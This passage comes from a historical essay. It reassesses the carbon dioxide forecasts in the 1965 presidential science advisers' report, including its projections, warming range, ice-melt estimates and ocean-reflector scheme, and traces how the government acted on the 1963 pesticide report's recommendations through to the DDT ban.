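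The subpanel used the same equations to test for other sources. If an unknown source had produced half as much carbon dioxide as fuel did, plants and soils would have had to take up the surplus. In the example above, they would have grown by almost 9 percent, and no one had noticed this. The subpanel concluded "with fair assurance" that fossil fuels were now the only source adding to the total. It also estimated directly that volcanoes gave off roughly a hundredth as much as fuel, and that cement-making and other uses of limestone gave off about 1 percent as much.

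The subpanel acknowledged a weakness in the carbon-14 argument. The natural level of carbon-14 varies by 1 or 2 percent from century to century, which is as large as the effect the subpanel was measuring. The ocean's share was therefore quite uncertain, and with a Suess effect of 1 percent the same example gives 32 percent instead of 12. The conclusion about earlier decades was weaker too, because farmers had enlarged the world's cultivated land by about half since the mid-nineteenth century, and ploughing exposes humus that decays into carbon dioxide. The subpanel thought this might have raised the amount in the air by up to 2.5 percent, after plants and the ocean had absorbed their share.

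### Projecting the rise to 2000

Fuel burning had grown by an average of 3.2 percent a year for a century, and by 5 percent a year from 1954 to 1962. The subpanel calculated the total carbon dioxide that fuel would produce from 1860 to the end of the twentieth century if growth stopped, continued at 3.2 percent or continued at 5 percent. It assumed that half would remain in the air.

All the figures below are percentages of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in 1950. The last column, added here to the subpanel's results, subtracts the 13.8 percent that burning fuel had already produced by 1959 and halves the remainder.

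| Annual growth in fuel burning | Produced from 1860 to 1999 | Rise in the air since 1860 | Part of the rise still to come after 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 14 | 7 |
| 3.2 percent | 42.0 | 21 | 14 |
| 5 percent | 58.8 | 29 | 22 |

The subpanel rounded the range to 14 to 30 percent. From then on it used a rise of about 25 percent by 2000 "for convenience", rather than choosing between the three growth rates. That figure came from applying the same assumptions to a 1956 United Nations forecast of the world's energy needs.

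These projections seem to contain a slip. The subpanel wrote that its no-growth case held fuel burning at the 1959 level, which the appendix elsewhere says added carbon dioxide equal to 0.44 percent of the atmosphere's total each year. But the no-growth totals rise by only 3.5 percentage points a decade, or 0.35 a year, which is the average for the 1950s. The other two columns in the table also fit a starting value of 0.35. Starting from 0.44 instead, the three growth rates give rises of about 16, 25 and 35 percent, so the whole range was probably somewhat low. The corrected middle value happens to match the United Nations figure.

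The subpanel also asked what would happen if people burned all the recoverable coal, oil and gas. The estimated reserves, about three-quarters of them coal and lignite, would produce a little over three times as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere contained. If half stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by almost 170 percent, which the appendix's conclusions round up to "nearly a 200%" increase. At the then-current rate of growth, people could nearly use up the reserves within 150 years. Burning a little more than half of them would double the carbon dioxide in the air.

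### 25 percent above what?

The appendix and the main text give the same percentage increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 but measure it from different dates. The appendix uses the United Nations forecast to arrive at 25 percent more than "the amount present during the 19th Century". The main text, on page 9, predicts about 25 percent more "than at present". The White House release repeated the main text's version.

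Only the appendix's version follows from the arithmetic, because all of the subpanel's totals begin in 1860. It also agrees with an earlier forecast by the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, whose work the subpanel cited. Science News' *Forecast 25% increase in air's carbon dioxide* reports that Bolin expected a 25 percent rise over the 150 years ending in 2000. The appendix's conclusions may have caused the mistake. There the subpanel wrote that the increase "will be close to 25%" by 2000 but gave no starting date, and someone condensing the conclusions for the main text could easily have assumed that the increase was measured from 1965.

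The subpanel estimated that the concentration in 1960 was already about 7 percent higher than in the mid-nineteenth century. A total rise of 25 percent would therefore leave a further rise of about 17 percent after 1960 (1.25 ÷ 1.07 = 1.17). The main text in effect increased the forecast by half.

Neither version matched the later record. Hudson gives the 1965 concentration as about 320 ppm, so the main text's rise of 25 percent above "present" would have meant 400 ppm in 2000. The appendix's rise of 25 percent from the pre-industrial level would have meant about 350 ppm. The actual level in 2000 was 370 ppm, according to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, so the main text was about 30 ppm too high and the appendix about 20 ppm too low. Marianne Lavelle, in a 2015 article on the Bay Planning Coalition's website, puts the rise at 15.5 percent from 1965 to 2000 and 25 percent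 from 1965 to 2015, so the increase forecast in the main text came about fifteen years late. By 2025 the level had reached 425 ppm.

The subpanel's forecast of the coming rise was good. The rise since 1965 was 15.5 percent, close to the middle of the 7 to 22 percent range in the last column of the table above. Lavelle calls the estimate "on-target" because 15.5 percent falls between 14 and 30 percent, but that range is the forecast for the rise since 1860.

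The subpanel was less accurate about the past. The increase from about 280 ppm before industry to 370 ppm in 2000 was 32 percent, slightly above the top of the subpanel's range. Most of the gap arose before 1965, by which time the concentration had risen by about 14 percent, not the 7 percent the subpanel calculated. The subpanel counted only fossil fuels and left out the clearing of land for farming, which it mentioned and which probably explains part of the difference. Keeling himself raised the estimate in 1969, putting the rise since 1850 at about 10 percent.

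### From carbon dioxide to temperature

The subpanel was much less sure about warming. Near the start of the appendix, it wrote that even now "we cannot make a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the effects on climate. But it gave a range for the warming, using a 1963 paper by the German meteorologist Fritz Möller.

Möller calculated the balance of radiation at the Earth's surface, starting from an average temperature of 15°C, 75 percent relative humidity and a half-cloudy sky. From his results the subpanel worked out that 25 percent more carbon dioxide could warm the surface by between 0.6°C and 4°C. Nearly all of this range comes from the assumption made about water vapour. If the weight of water in the air doesn't change as the air warms, the temperature rises by only 0.6°C. If the relative humidity doesn't change, the air holds more vapour, which traps more heat, as Hulburt had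 pointed out, and the temperature rises by 4°C.

The subpanel wrote that doubling carbon dioxide would have about three times the effect of a 25 percent rise, which implies warming of between about 2°C and 12°C. The upper end was far above earlier estimates by Plass (3.6°C) and the Conservation Foundation's group (2.1°C).

The subpanel thought Möller's figures were probably too high because he had considered only radiation. The surface also loses heat through evaporation and rising warm air, which carry the heat up to levels where it can escape to space more easily. Syukuro Manabe and Robert Strickler of the Weather Bureau had just built a model of a column of air that allowed for rising air. With the amount of water vapour held constant, it gave a somewhat smaller rise than Möller's 0.6°C. The subpanel had no figure from this model for constant relative humidity, so it could not say how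 far Möller's 4°C should come down. Keeling's 1969 review, drawing on Manabe's later work, used 2.8°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to about 0.9°C for a 25 percent rise.

Around 2000 the Earth's surface was roughly 0.7°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, near the bottom of the subpanel's range. This supports the subpanel's judgment that the upper figure was too high. It is a weak test of Möller's calculation, though, because the ocean warms slowly, which delays the full effect, and because other gases and particles also changed the climate.

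The report's firmest climate prediction was about the stratosphere. High in the atmosphere there is far more carbon dioxide than water vapour, and adding more carbon dioxide makes the air give off heat more effectively. In Manabe's model, a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide cooled the air by about 2°C at 30 kilometres and 4°C at 40 kilometres. The subpanel wrote that changes in the stratosphere would "almost certainly" be significant, but only that the rise "may be sufficient" to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate.

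### Why the past temperature record could not settle it

If carbon dioxide warms the Earth, the rise in its concentration since 1860 should already have had some effect. Guy Callendar had argued in the 1930s and 1940s that it had. He believed the concentration had risen by at least 10 percent between 1850 and 1940, and that this was enough to explain the warming of northern Europe and North America since the 1880s.

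The subpanel disagreed. By 1940, burning fuel had produced carbon dioxide equal to 7.9 percent of the amount in the air. If half of it stayed in the air, the amount there had risen by only about 4 percent. The subpanel thought this was probably too little to explain the warming, which the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell had shown was worldwide. Mitchell found that average temperatures rose by 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940, and that winters between latitudes 40° and 70° north warmed by 1.6°C.

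The temperature record after 1940 was even harder to reconcile with warming from carbon dioxide. Between 1940 and 1960 the Earth cooled by about 0.1°C, although more than 40 percent of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels entered the air in that time. The subpanel concluded that natural or other variation, which it called climatic "noise", had at least partly hidden any effect of carbon dioxide. This was a fair reading, but it left physical theory as the best evidence for future warming, since temperature measurements did not yet show a clear sign of it. Oreskes and colleagues explain that scientists later attributed the mid-century cooling to smoke, sulphate and other particles that reflect sunlight. Much of this pollution came from the same fuels.

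### How fast the ice could melt

Some earlier writers had feared a sudden melting of the Antarctic ice cap. The subpanel tested this with a heat budget. The ice covers 14 million square kilometres to a depth of about 3 kilometres, and melting it all would take 4 × 10²⁴ calories. Winds and ocean currents already carry about 10²² calories a year toward Antarctica across latitude 70°, and that heat escapes to space without much measurable effect on the ice. If the flow increased by 10 percent and all the extra heat went into melting ice, the ice cap would take 4,000 years to melt (4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²¹).

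The other estimate assumed a change in the planet's heat balance. The subpanel supposed that 25 percent more carbon dioxide might alter the radiation at the surface by 2 percent, or 2 × 10²² calories a year. If half of that heat went into melting Antarctic ice, the ice cap would melt in 400 years. The appendix does not explain how so much of the extra heat would reach such a small, cold region, so the 400 years is better read as a limit on how quickly the ice could melt than as a forecast.

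Complete melting would raise the sea by 400 feet. The subpanel assumed this would take 1,000 years, a round number between its two estimates, and calculated a rise of 4 feet a decade, about a hundred times the rate at the time. A Physics Today commentary on the appendix notes that the subpanel listed melting ice and rising seas as possible effects but did not present either as likely. Newspapers were less careful. One editorial that November mentioned scientists' fears of flooded coastal cities but gave none of these time scales.

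The appendix also described smaller effects, closer to what people had already seen. The North Atlantic had warmed by 1 to 2°C between 1880 and 1940, and cod had become much more plentiful around Greenland. Lakes and rivers would become slightly more acidic as they absorbed more carbon dioxide, with their pH falling by about 0.1. The subpanel did not expect this to harm most plants. Some plants might grow faster with more carbon dioxide if they had enough water, light and nutrients.

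### Measurements and models

The 1965 report made "more than 100" recommendations, by Johnson's count. They covered actions against pollution, coordination between agencies, measurement, technical development, research and staff training. The carbon dioxide recommendations that Oreskes and colleagues identify were for further study. The panel wanted the Environmental Science Services Administration, the Commerce Department agency that then included the Weather Bureau, to measure precisely how much carbon dioxide was in the air. It also wanted more research on how the ocean and living things remove the gas.

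Revelle's subpanel made more specific recommendations in the appendix. It said the Weather Bureau and its partners should continue their precise measurements "for the next several decades", and that researchers should study in more depth how the ocean, plants and soils exchange carbon dioxide with the air. It also recommended monitoring the temperature at different heights in the stratosphere around the world, because it expected the clearest change there.

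The Weather Bureau was already building a climate model, so the subpanel did not have to ask for one. The Bureau's existing models treated the air as a single column, but carbon dioxide affects the poles, the tropics, summer and winter differently, and those differences drive the winds. Predicting the result would require a model that combined radiation with the movement of the whole atmosphere. The subpanel, which included Smagorinsky, who was close to the work, thought such a model might be ready within two years and produce useful predictions within two or three. Later climate assessments took much longer than that to settle on a range.

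### Reflecting particles on the sea

The subpanel proposed exploring only one way to limit the warming, which was to change the climate in the opposite direction. It wrote that "the possibilities of deliberately bringing about countervailing climatic changes" needed thorough study because the changes from carbon dioxide could harm people. The main text has a shorter version of the same idea.

The subpanel considered raising the Earth's reflectivity by spreading tiny reflecting particles over large areas of ocean. The particles would float near the surface and reflect sunlight that dark water would otherwise absorb. Producing enough of them to partially cover a square mile might cost $100. The subpanel estimated that a 1 percent change in reflectivity might cost about $500 million a year (roughly $5 billion in today's money), and did not consider this excessive given how much depends on the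 climate.

The calculation can be partly reconstructed. At $100 a square mile, $500 million buys particles for 5 million square miles, which is about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface and more than one and a half times the area of the 48 contiguous states. If a "1 percent change" means that the Earth as a whole reflects one more percentage point of incoming sunlight, the treated water would have to reflect about 40 percentage points more than before (1 ÷ 0.025). Clouds would reduce the benefit by blocking some of the light. Spreading the particles in the tropics, as the subpanel suggested, would increase it, because more sunlight falls there. The area is therefore plausible only if the "partial" covering is very bright. If the subpanel meant a 1 percent increase in the present albedo, a much thinner layer would be enough, but it would also cool the Earth much less.

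The price is harder to defend because the $100 covers only producing the particles, not the ships, aircraft or crews needed to spread them. The annual total also covers only one application a year. If waves and currents cleared the particles away in a month, the same coverage would cost twelve times as much, or $6 billion a year. The scheme also might not have cancelled the effect of the carbon dioxide. In its ice calculation, the subpanel had supposed a 2 percent change in the radiation balance by 2000, more than a 1 percent change in reflectivity would offset.

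Oddly for a report on pollution, the appendix does not discuss what millions of square miles of floating particles would do to fish, plankton or beaches. It suggests that the technique might help to prevent hurricanes. The subpanel also mentioned making high, thin clouds by releasing particles on which ice forms. But according to the work it cited by Manabe and Strickler, such clouds tend to warm the surface, so more of them would generally make the problem worse. The subpanel hoped only that they might change air circulation in some helpful way.

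### No call to burn less

The carbon dioxide appendix contains no recommendation to burn less coal, oil or gas. The main text's paragraph on climate describes the danger and then immediately discusses the deliberate changes that might offset it. The recommendations on carbon dioxide that Oreskes and colleagues describe are for measurement and research.

Two of the panel's other proposals could have reduced carbon dioxide emissions, though neither was a climate measure. The panel favoured special taxes on polluters, and a heading in the appendix called carbon dioxide "the invisible pollutant", so a broad enough tax might in principle have applied to it. The panel also expected the country to need a nonpolluting replacement for the petrol engine because of engine pollution, which the White House release linked to smog. However, a cleaner petrol engine could have eliminated smog while emitting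 just as much carbon dioxide.

The subpanel calculated that if fuel burning grew by 3.2 percent a year, the carbon dioxide in the air would rise by another 14 percent between 1959 and the end of the century. If burning stopped growing, the further rise would be 7 percent. The subpanel used the two cases to show how uncertain the future concentration was. It did not present slower growth in fuel use as something a government might choose, although its projections would have let it do so.

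## The view that the pesticide warning succeeded

President Kennedy acted on the President's Science Advisory Committee's pesticide report before the public had read it. In a statement at the front of the report, dated 15 May 1963, he wrote that he had "already requested the responsible agencies to implement the recommendations". He also promised to send Congress proposals for new laws.

Eleven years later, in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel presented the report as an example of the advisory system at its best, under the heading "A Success Story". They said they wanted it to offset their next four chapters, which are about less successful cases, so even they did not treat it as typical.

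### Primack and von Hippel's case

Their main point is that Kennedy got sound advice that his departments were not giving him. During the panel's work, officials from the Department of Agriculture told it, in what one member called a "long hot session", that they were going to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent pesticide considerably more toxic than DDT to eradicate the white-fringed beetle. The panel objected vigorously, but the department sprayed on schedule. If a president had asked only the department about such a program, he would have heard only from the people running it.

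Primack and von Hippel also credit the panel with improving the scientific debate. The chairmen of the National Academy's two pesticide committees had both written hostile reviews of *Silent Spring*. William Darby's was titled "Silence, Miss Carson". I. L. Baldwin wrote in *Science* that most scientists who knew the field felt the danger was slight, but he didn't explain how they could know this when hardly anyone had run the tests that Carson wanted. Primack and von Hippel say the controversy continued after the panel reported, but with more reasoning and less abuse. They offer no measure of this change, and they admit that it might be "grandiloquent" to call PSAC a high court of science. The Environment & Society Portal similarly credits the report with doing much to silence Carson's critics, and notes that foreign reviewers of her book often mentioned the Kennedy panel's support.

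Their last claim is that the pesticide report, together with the broader 1965 report, started the government's turn away from massive campaigns to eradicate insects and reduced resistance within the government to further steps. They do not claim that PSAC ended the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides. Ending it took another decade of work by groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund, which was both a public-interest law firm and a scientists' campaign.

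### What became of each recommendation

The panel made enough specific requests that this verdict can be tested fairly directly. The table lists the main requests in the order the government acted on them.

| What the panel asked for | What followed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clear roles for three departments in registering pesticides | The three secretaries agreed to share applications and information | April 1964 |
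| An end to protest registration | Congress abolished it and ended existing protest registrations | May 1964 |
| A registration number on every label | Congress authorised the requirement, and Agriculture proposed a rule | May 1964 |
| An Academy study of "zero tolerance" and "no residue" | The Academy accepted the task | By May 1964 |
| Continuing review of federal spraying | Agriculture set up a group to evaluate its own programs | By May 1964 |
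| More research on safer and nonchemical controls | The administration requested $29 million more, and Congress granted at least part of it | July to September 1964 |
| A network to monitor residues | Federal agencies built one that covered food and people well, but the wider environment poorly | By 1969 |
| Restrictions based on "reasonable doubt" of safety | A federal court adopted a similar test for starting cancellation proceedings | Early 1970s |
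| Legal protection for fish and wildlife | Congress wrote environmental protection into the pesticide law | October 1972 |
| Elimination of persistent toxic pesticides | The government banned DDT, then restricted dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor | 1972 to the 1980s |
| Publication of safety data | Congress opened health and safety data to public scrutiny | 1978 |
| Re-examination of old toxicity data | Congress passed a law to speed up a review that was still unfinished | 1988 |

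Half of the changes in this table came within sixteen months of the report, which is quick for a government. But the early changes affected procedures, labels and budgets, and took hardly any products off the market. The recommendations that threatened the sale of established chemicals took much longer to carry out.

### Ending protest registration

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on pollution on 16 May 1963, the day after Kennedy released the report. The Secretary of Agriculture soon told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he strongly supported ending protest registration, which let a company sell a pesticide after his department had refused to register it. Ribicoff and Senator James Pearson introduced a bill to end the practice.

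But when reporters asked which products were on sale under the rule, the department refused to name them. At the session of 4 June, printed in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards* (1963), Ribicoff called the refusal "utterly indefensible". He said he would disclose the list on the Senate floor if the department did not release it by the end of the day.

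Rachel Carson testified the same morning. She endorsed the panel's goal of eliminating persistent pesticides, saying she could see no other way to control the spreading contamination. She also wanted strict control of aerial spraying and a legal right to advance notice. Some people in New York State had learned by chance, only two or three days ahead, that planes were coming to spray for gypsy moths. Their lawyers told them this left no time to go to court.

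President Johnson signed *Public Law 88-305* (1964) on 12 May 1964, almost a year after the report. The law ended protest registration and gave companies a way to appeal, as the panel had advised. If the department refused or cancelled a registration, the company could go to a committee of experts chosen by the National Academy of Sciences, then to a public hearing, and finally to a federal appeals court.

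The appeals could be slow. A company had 30 days to contest a cancellation. The experts then had 60 days, which the secretary could extend to 120, and the secretary had 90 days to decide. The company had another 60 days to demand a hearing, and the secretary had 90 days after the hearing to rule. These limits add up to 330 to 390 days, not counting the hearing, and the product could stay on sale throughout. The secretary could stop sales at once only by finding an "imminent hazard to the public". The experts also had to keep the company's data confidential, whereas the panel had wanted the government to publish all such data.

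M. R. Clarkson of the Department of Agriculture told Congress that companies had demanded protest registration only on "rare occasions", so this reform can have removed few dangerous products from the shelves. The new cancellation procedure probably mattered more, because once the department issued a notice, the company had to prove that its product met the law's requirements.

Clarkson was speaking at a hearing on 26 May 1964, recorded in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Administration of Pesticide Laws and Regulations* (1964), where he also listed several other changes. Under the April agreement, Agriculture would send the health and interior departments a weekly list of applications for registration, and each department had named a scientist to deal with the others. Since March, rules had required a clear warning on the front of every label, including "Keep Out of Reach of Children"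 or its equivalent.

The chairman that day, W. R. Poage of Texas, was more worried about farmers. He complained that dairymen in Virginia and Maryland had fed their cows treated alfalfa all winter, until officials condemned it because somebody had invented a machine that could detect far smaller traces of poison. "Zero tolerance" meant that the FDA allowed no residue of a very toxic compound on a crop, and "no residue" meant that Agriculture expected none to remain. The flaw in these rules was that better instruments could overturn either judgment without any change in the food. The panel had served farmers as well as their critics by recommending that the National Academy study the problem, and the Academy had agreed by the time of the hearing.

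### Money for research

On 8 July 1964 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, asked Johnson for an extra $29 million for the Department of Agriculture's work on pesticides, which would raise the year's total by nearly three-quarters, to $69 million. In his letter, included in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Agriculture Appropriations for 1965* (1964), Gordon attributed the program to the secretary's "careful consideration" of PSAC's recommendations. The program's stated aim was the "eventual elimination of the need for using hazardous chemicals" in farming, which a department could pursue for decades while farmers went on spraying, whereas the panel had wanted to eliminate the persistent chemicals themselves.

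The department's own research service would get $13.8 million of the extra money, and research through the states would get $8.8 million. About $6.6 million of the research service's share would go to biological controls. Scientists would breed insect diseases and try the sterile-male method against pests such as the boll weevil. The method had already worked on the screwworm fly. They also hoped to lure insects with sound, since an amplified recording of the female mosquito's call had drawn large numbers of males.

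The amount Congress granted is harder to establish, because the *Department of Agriculture and Related Agencies Appropriation Act, 1965* (1964) gives no separate total for pesticides. It fully funded the four laboratory projects in the research request, at about $1.6 million in total. Forest research received $1.9 million of the $2.75 million requested. The state research service received $7.5 million more than the administration had wanted before July, while the requested increase was $8.8 million. The account that paid for pest control and pesticide registration received $68.8 million, slightly less than the administration had sought even without the extra money. Most of these accounts also covered other work, so the comparison is rough, but research seems to have done better than regulation.

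Wildlife research also got some attention. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Request Removal of Ceiling on Pesticide Research Program* (1965) announced that Secretary Stewart Udall had asked Congress to lift a spending limit on a study of pesticides in the environment that dated from 1958.

Within three years, PSAC returned to pesticides in the 1965 report's long appendix on pest control. Primack and von Hippel regard the lack of such follow-up as one of the worst faults of temporary panels, since "while committees come and go, the problems remain". The evidence about wildlife had grown since 1963. Johnson's Task Force on Environmental Pollution had reported residues in Antarctic penguins and Arctic snowy owls, and thought pesticides had probably contributed to recent drastic declines in eagles and ospreys.

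### Monitoring and the 1969 review

In November 1966 George Mehren, an assistant secretary of agriculture, wrote to the National Academy's president, Frederick Seitz, asking the Academy to assess the latest information on pesticide residues. Mehren quoted the pesticide report's recommendations on monitoring and on eliminating persistent pesticides, which PSAC had issued while Seitz was a member. The National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, gives this history in the preface to its *Report of Committee on Persistent Pesticides*. The committee did not meet until December 1967 and reported in 1969. It found "demonstrable progress" on some of PSAC's recommendations but was concerned about how much remained to be done.

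In August 1969, a trade magazine printed the committee's conclusions alongside an article against DDT by the biologist Charles Wurster. The committee's fifteen scientists had heard 83 principal witnesses. They judged that the national monitoring program gave adequate information about residues in people and their food, but not in the environment generally, because it covered only selected parts of the environment. They found no evidence that existing residues harmed people, but concluded that persistent pesticides were harming some wildlife species and threatening the existence of others.

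They also reported that DDT use fell substantially in the ten years to June 1967. Some of that fall may have come too early to count as a success for PSAC, because the ten years began in 1957, well before the panel met. Use of the other chlorinated hydrocarbon insecticides showed no important change over the same period. The panel had found dieldrin and chlordane at least as worrying as DDT, so if its advice had been changing farmers' habits, use of those chemicals should have fallen too. Farmers may have had other reasons to give up DDT, such as insects becoming resistant to it.

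In July 1969 the Department of Agriculture suspended the use of nine persistent pesticides, including DDT, dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor, in its own spraying programs. The panel had proposed such restrictions as a "first step" six years earlier. The department intended the suspension to last only through a review of about 30 days. A spokesman said its purpose was to "show response" to the Academy's study and to conservationists, and that the department opposed any across-the-board ban.

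Primack and von Hippel's claim about eradication also needs some qualification. In *Rhetoric and Response*, the historian Michelle Mart (2010) traces the turn against mass spraying to the campaigns the Department of Agriculture launched in 1957 against the fire ant and the gypsy moth. Fish and birds died after the fire ant spraying, farmers and conservationists protested, and a group on Long Island went to court over the gypsy moth program. PSAC therefore strengthened a reaction that was already under way. The department also had not given up on eradication by 1964. Clarkson told the House committee that officials turned to control when they did not know enough about an invading insect to eradicate it. The July budget request praised a new bait for "improved eradication" of fire ants, which needed only a seventh of an ounce of insecticide per acre. The department had begun to use less poison,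 but it still wanted to eliminate fire ants.

### The lawsuits and the DDT ban

The Environmental Defense Fund and four other groups petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, to cancel every registration of DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. Hardin issued cancellation notices for four uses, invited comments on the rest and did nothing about suspension. When the groups sued, the department argued that only companies that held or were seeking a registration could challenge its decisions.

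In 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument (Large, 1973, *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*). Judge David Bazelon pointed out that the law let "any person who will be adversely affected" by an order ask a court to review it. People exposed to DDT could qualify, and an environmental group could represent them. The court also held that the department could not avoid review by failing to decide, because endless delay over suspension had the same effect as a refusal.

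Later that year President Richard Nixon's administration moved pesticide regulation from Agriculture to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its head, William Ruckelshaus, became the defendant in the case and also declined to suspend DDT. In a second decision the court ruled that a substantial question about a pesticide's safety was enough to require cancellation notices. The maker would then have to prove at a hearing that the product was safe. This was close to the panel's "reasonable doubt" standard but weaker in one way, because doubt only opened the proceedings.

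Ruckelshaus announced a ban on DDT on 14 June 1972. On 21 October Nixon signed the *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, which had been stuck in Congress for two sessions, according to *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act* in the trade magazine WTT. Large gives three reasons the country needed a new law: the old one had no proper way for the public to take part, its standards for suspending and cancelling a product were vague, and it relied on labels. A farmer could follow a label perfectly while the chemical drifted onto other land. The new act let officials certify the people who applied pesticides, which gave the government some control over use as well as sale.

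Dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor took longer to restrict. The Environment & Society Portal reports that the EPA eventually banned or severely restricted all three, along with DDT, aldrin and endrin, and credits the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The credit is probably a mistake, because that act excludes pesticides and the EPA's main action against dieldrin came in 1974. Restrictions on chlordane and heptachlor began in 1975. Exterminators could still use all three against termites until the late 1980s.

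Farm interests won back some ground when Congress amended the pesticide law in November 1975. *FIFRA Amendment*, a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, nevertheless judges that the law's environmental provisions had shown "remarkable strength" under pressure from an experienced lobby. (FIFRA is the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the main pesticide law.)

The panel's advice about evidence had the poorest record. In 1963 it asked the government to re-examine the toxicity data on pesticides already in use. Fourteen years later, *FIFRA Amendments* (1977) objected that the bills before Congress would speed up registration without providing for anyone to verify the companies' data. In *Federal Pesticide Act of 1978 Statement on Signing S. 1678 Into Law*, President Jimmy Carter (1978) welcomed the resulting law's return of "vital health and safety information" to public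 scrutiny. The review of old products was still far from complete in October 1988, when President Ronald Reagan signed amendments to speed it up. Gray (1989), a senior EPA attorney, notes that the agency had been heavily criticized for its slowness.

### Nine years and a court order

One objection to calling this a success is that the panel's main goal was to eliminate persistent pesticides. The government took nine years to ban the best known of them, and acted only after environmental groups had beaten it in court. On this view, Primack and von Hippel credit the panel for the parts of its advice that were easy to carry out.

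One reply is that the panel had set no deadline. A better reply is that the environmental groups' lawsuits used a procedure that the report had helped to create. The words that Bazelon relied on, "any person who will be adversely affected", entered the pesticide law through the 1964 act, which Congress passed to carry out one of the panel's recommendations.

This link is real, but neither Congress nor the panel seems to have planned it. Large thinks Congress assumed that only manufacturers would care enough to sue. The panel asked for "a forum for appeal by interested parties", which could include the public, but when it discussed protest registration it mentioned only industry's need for an appeal. The groups might also have found another way into court without the clause.

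The huge response to the first Earth Day in April 1970 added new pressure, and by then there was also much more evidence that DDT harmed birds. The report made a ban easier to obtain, but it is much harder to argue that DDT would have stayed on the market without it.

### Carson's credit and the committee's

Primack and von Hippel acknowledge that Carson first brought the danger to general attention, and think that without *Silent Spring* the government would probably have kept relying on the National Academy's uncritical committees. Ribicoff announced the hearings in early April 1963, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary about the book and six weeks before PSAC reported, so Congress would have taken up pesticides even without PSAC's report. Mart gives Carson even more credit, calling her the godmother of the EPA, the DDT ban and the 1972 law.

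But officials usually cited the committee when they had to justify an action. The Secretary of Agriculture supported PSAC's recommendation when he told Ribicoff's subcommittee that protest registration should end. Gordon based the $29 million request on the panel's report, and Mehren quoted the report to the Academy three and a half years after it came out. Carson also cited it twice in her prepared testimony, for the goal of elimination and for its finding that most doctors knew little about pesticides. The Department of Agriculture had spent a year disputing Carson's book, but it could accept the same advice from the president's scientists without conceding that the book was right.

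Carson deserves the credit for getting the inquiry started, and probably for most of the public pressure that followed. PSAC deserves much of the credit for the administrative changes of 1964. Laboratory tests that followed its recommendations also showed, according to Primack and von Hippel, that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T could cause birth defects, a finding that was not in *Silent Spring*.

### The chemicals that replaced DDT

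The most troubling objection is that many farmers turned to the more acutely toxic organic phosphorus insecticides, such as parathion. Total pesticide use on American farms also grew, doubling by 1994 according to Mart. She argues that *Silent Spring* had such a limited effect partly because Carson and her supporters stressed that they opposed only the misuse of pesticides, which left farmers and companies free to go on much as before with different products. The same criticism applies to PSAC, whose panel wanted pesticide use to continue.

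In the panel's defence, it asked for research on safer substitutes rather than recommending this exchange, and the 1964 budget request shows that the government began to pay for that research. A poison that breaks down quickly is also arguably preferable. The panel noted that people poisoned by organic phosphorus compounds usually recover rapidly once exposure stops, whereas no one could remove DDT from the oceans.

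That defence is stronger for wildlife and the general public than for farmworkers, who bore most of the new risk. It also assumes that the substitutes disappeared from the environment, but the panel knew that parathion could last for months in soil and that chemists had recently found traces of it in deep wells.

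## The dispute over whether the carbon dioxide warning was heard

Congress changed the pesticide law and approved new money for research within sixteen months of the 1963 pesticide report. It did nothing comparable about carbon dioxide in the sixteen months after the 1965 report, and historians disagree about what this shows.

On one reading, officials filed the warning and forgot it. Hudson quotes a 1993 study by David Hart and David Victor, who found that the report "seems to have made little substantive impression on policymakers". They noted one exception, Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, who mentioned the concern in testimony to Congress and in his agency's 1966 annual report. The historian Spencer Weart thinks the report did put carbon dioxide on the official agenda at the highest level, but only as one item on a long list of problems, many of which seemed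 more pressing.

Oreskes and colleagues argue the opposite. They describe a "wide-ranging and largely forgotten conversation" about carbon dioxide among scientists, agency heads, members of Congress and White House staff. They believe this conversation shaped the Clean Air Act of 1970, which is still the main federal law on air pollution.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. An official can be informed of a danger without being persuaded that it requires a decision, and can be persuaded without acting. Hart and Victor looked for influence on policy, whereas most of the evidence in Oreskes and colleagues' article shows who was informed.

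### Johnson's two statements

On 8 February 1965 President Johnson told Congress that "this generation has altered the composition of the atmosphere on a global scale". He blamed radioactive materials and the buildup of carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. The message came nine months before the 1965 report. A more likely source is the 1964 task force on pollution, which had also written of changes "on a global scale". Hudson is sure that Roger Revelle supplied the words. *A 50th anniversary few remember* (Lavelle, 2015) reports that Johnson credited the message to his speechwriter Richard Goodwin's team, working with Interior Secretary Stewart Udall and the philanthropist Laurance Rockefeller. Both accounts could be true, since speechwriters often borrow from advisers.

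Johnson's sentence was about the air and did not mention warming. The rest of the message dealt mainly with dirty rivers, strip mines and roadside junkyards. Three days earlier, Johnson had telephoned Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, to ask for help with a senator who opposed part of the plan. He told Reuther that a more beautiful country would get families out driving on Sundays, "and we'll make more automobiles, and sell more!" He does not seem to have connected the cars with the carbon dioxide. According to Lavelle, the message shows a faith that industry could solve the problem of car exhaust. That faith was reasonable for smog but not for carbon dioxide.

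Johnson's November statement on the report did not mention carbon dioxide, although the White House release issued with it repeated the forecast of a 25 percent rise. He asked the departments to consider the recommendations and report back to him. Hudson follows the report's reception in some detail but cites no department's reply about carbon dioxide. The president of the American Petroleum Institute, however, discussed the forecast with the institute's members within three days.

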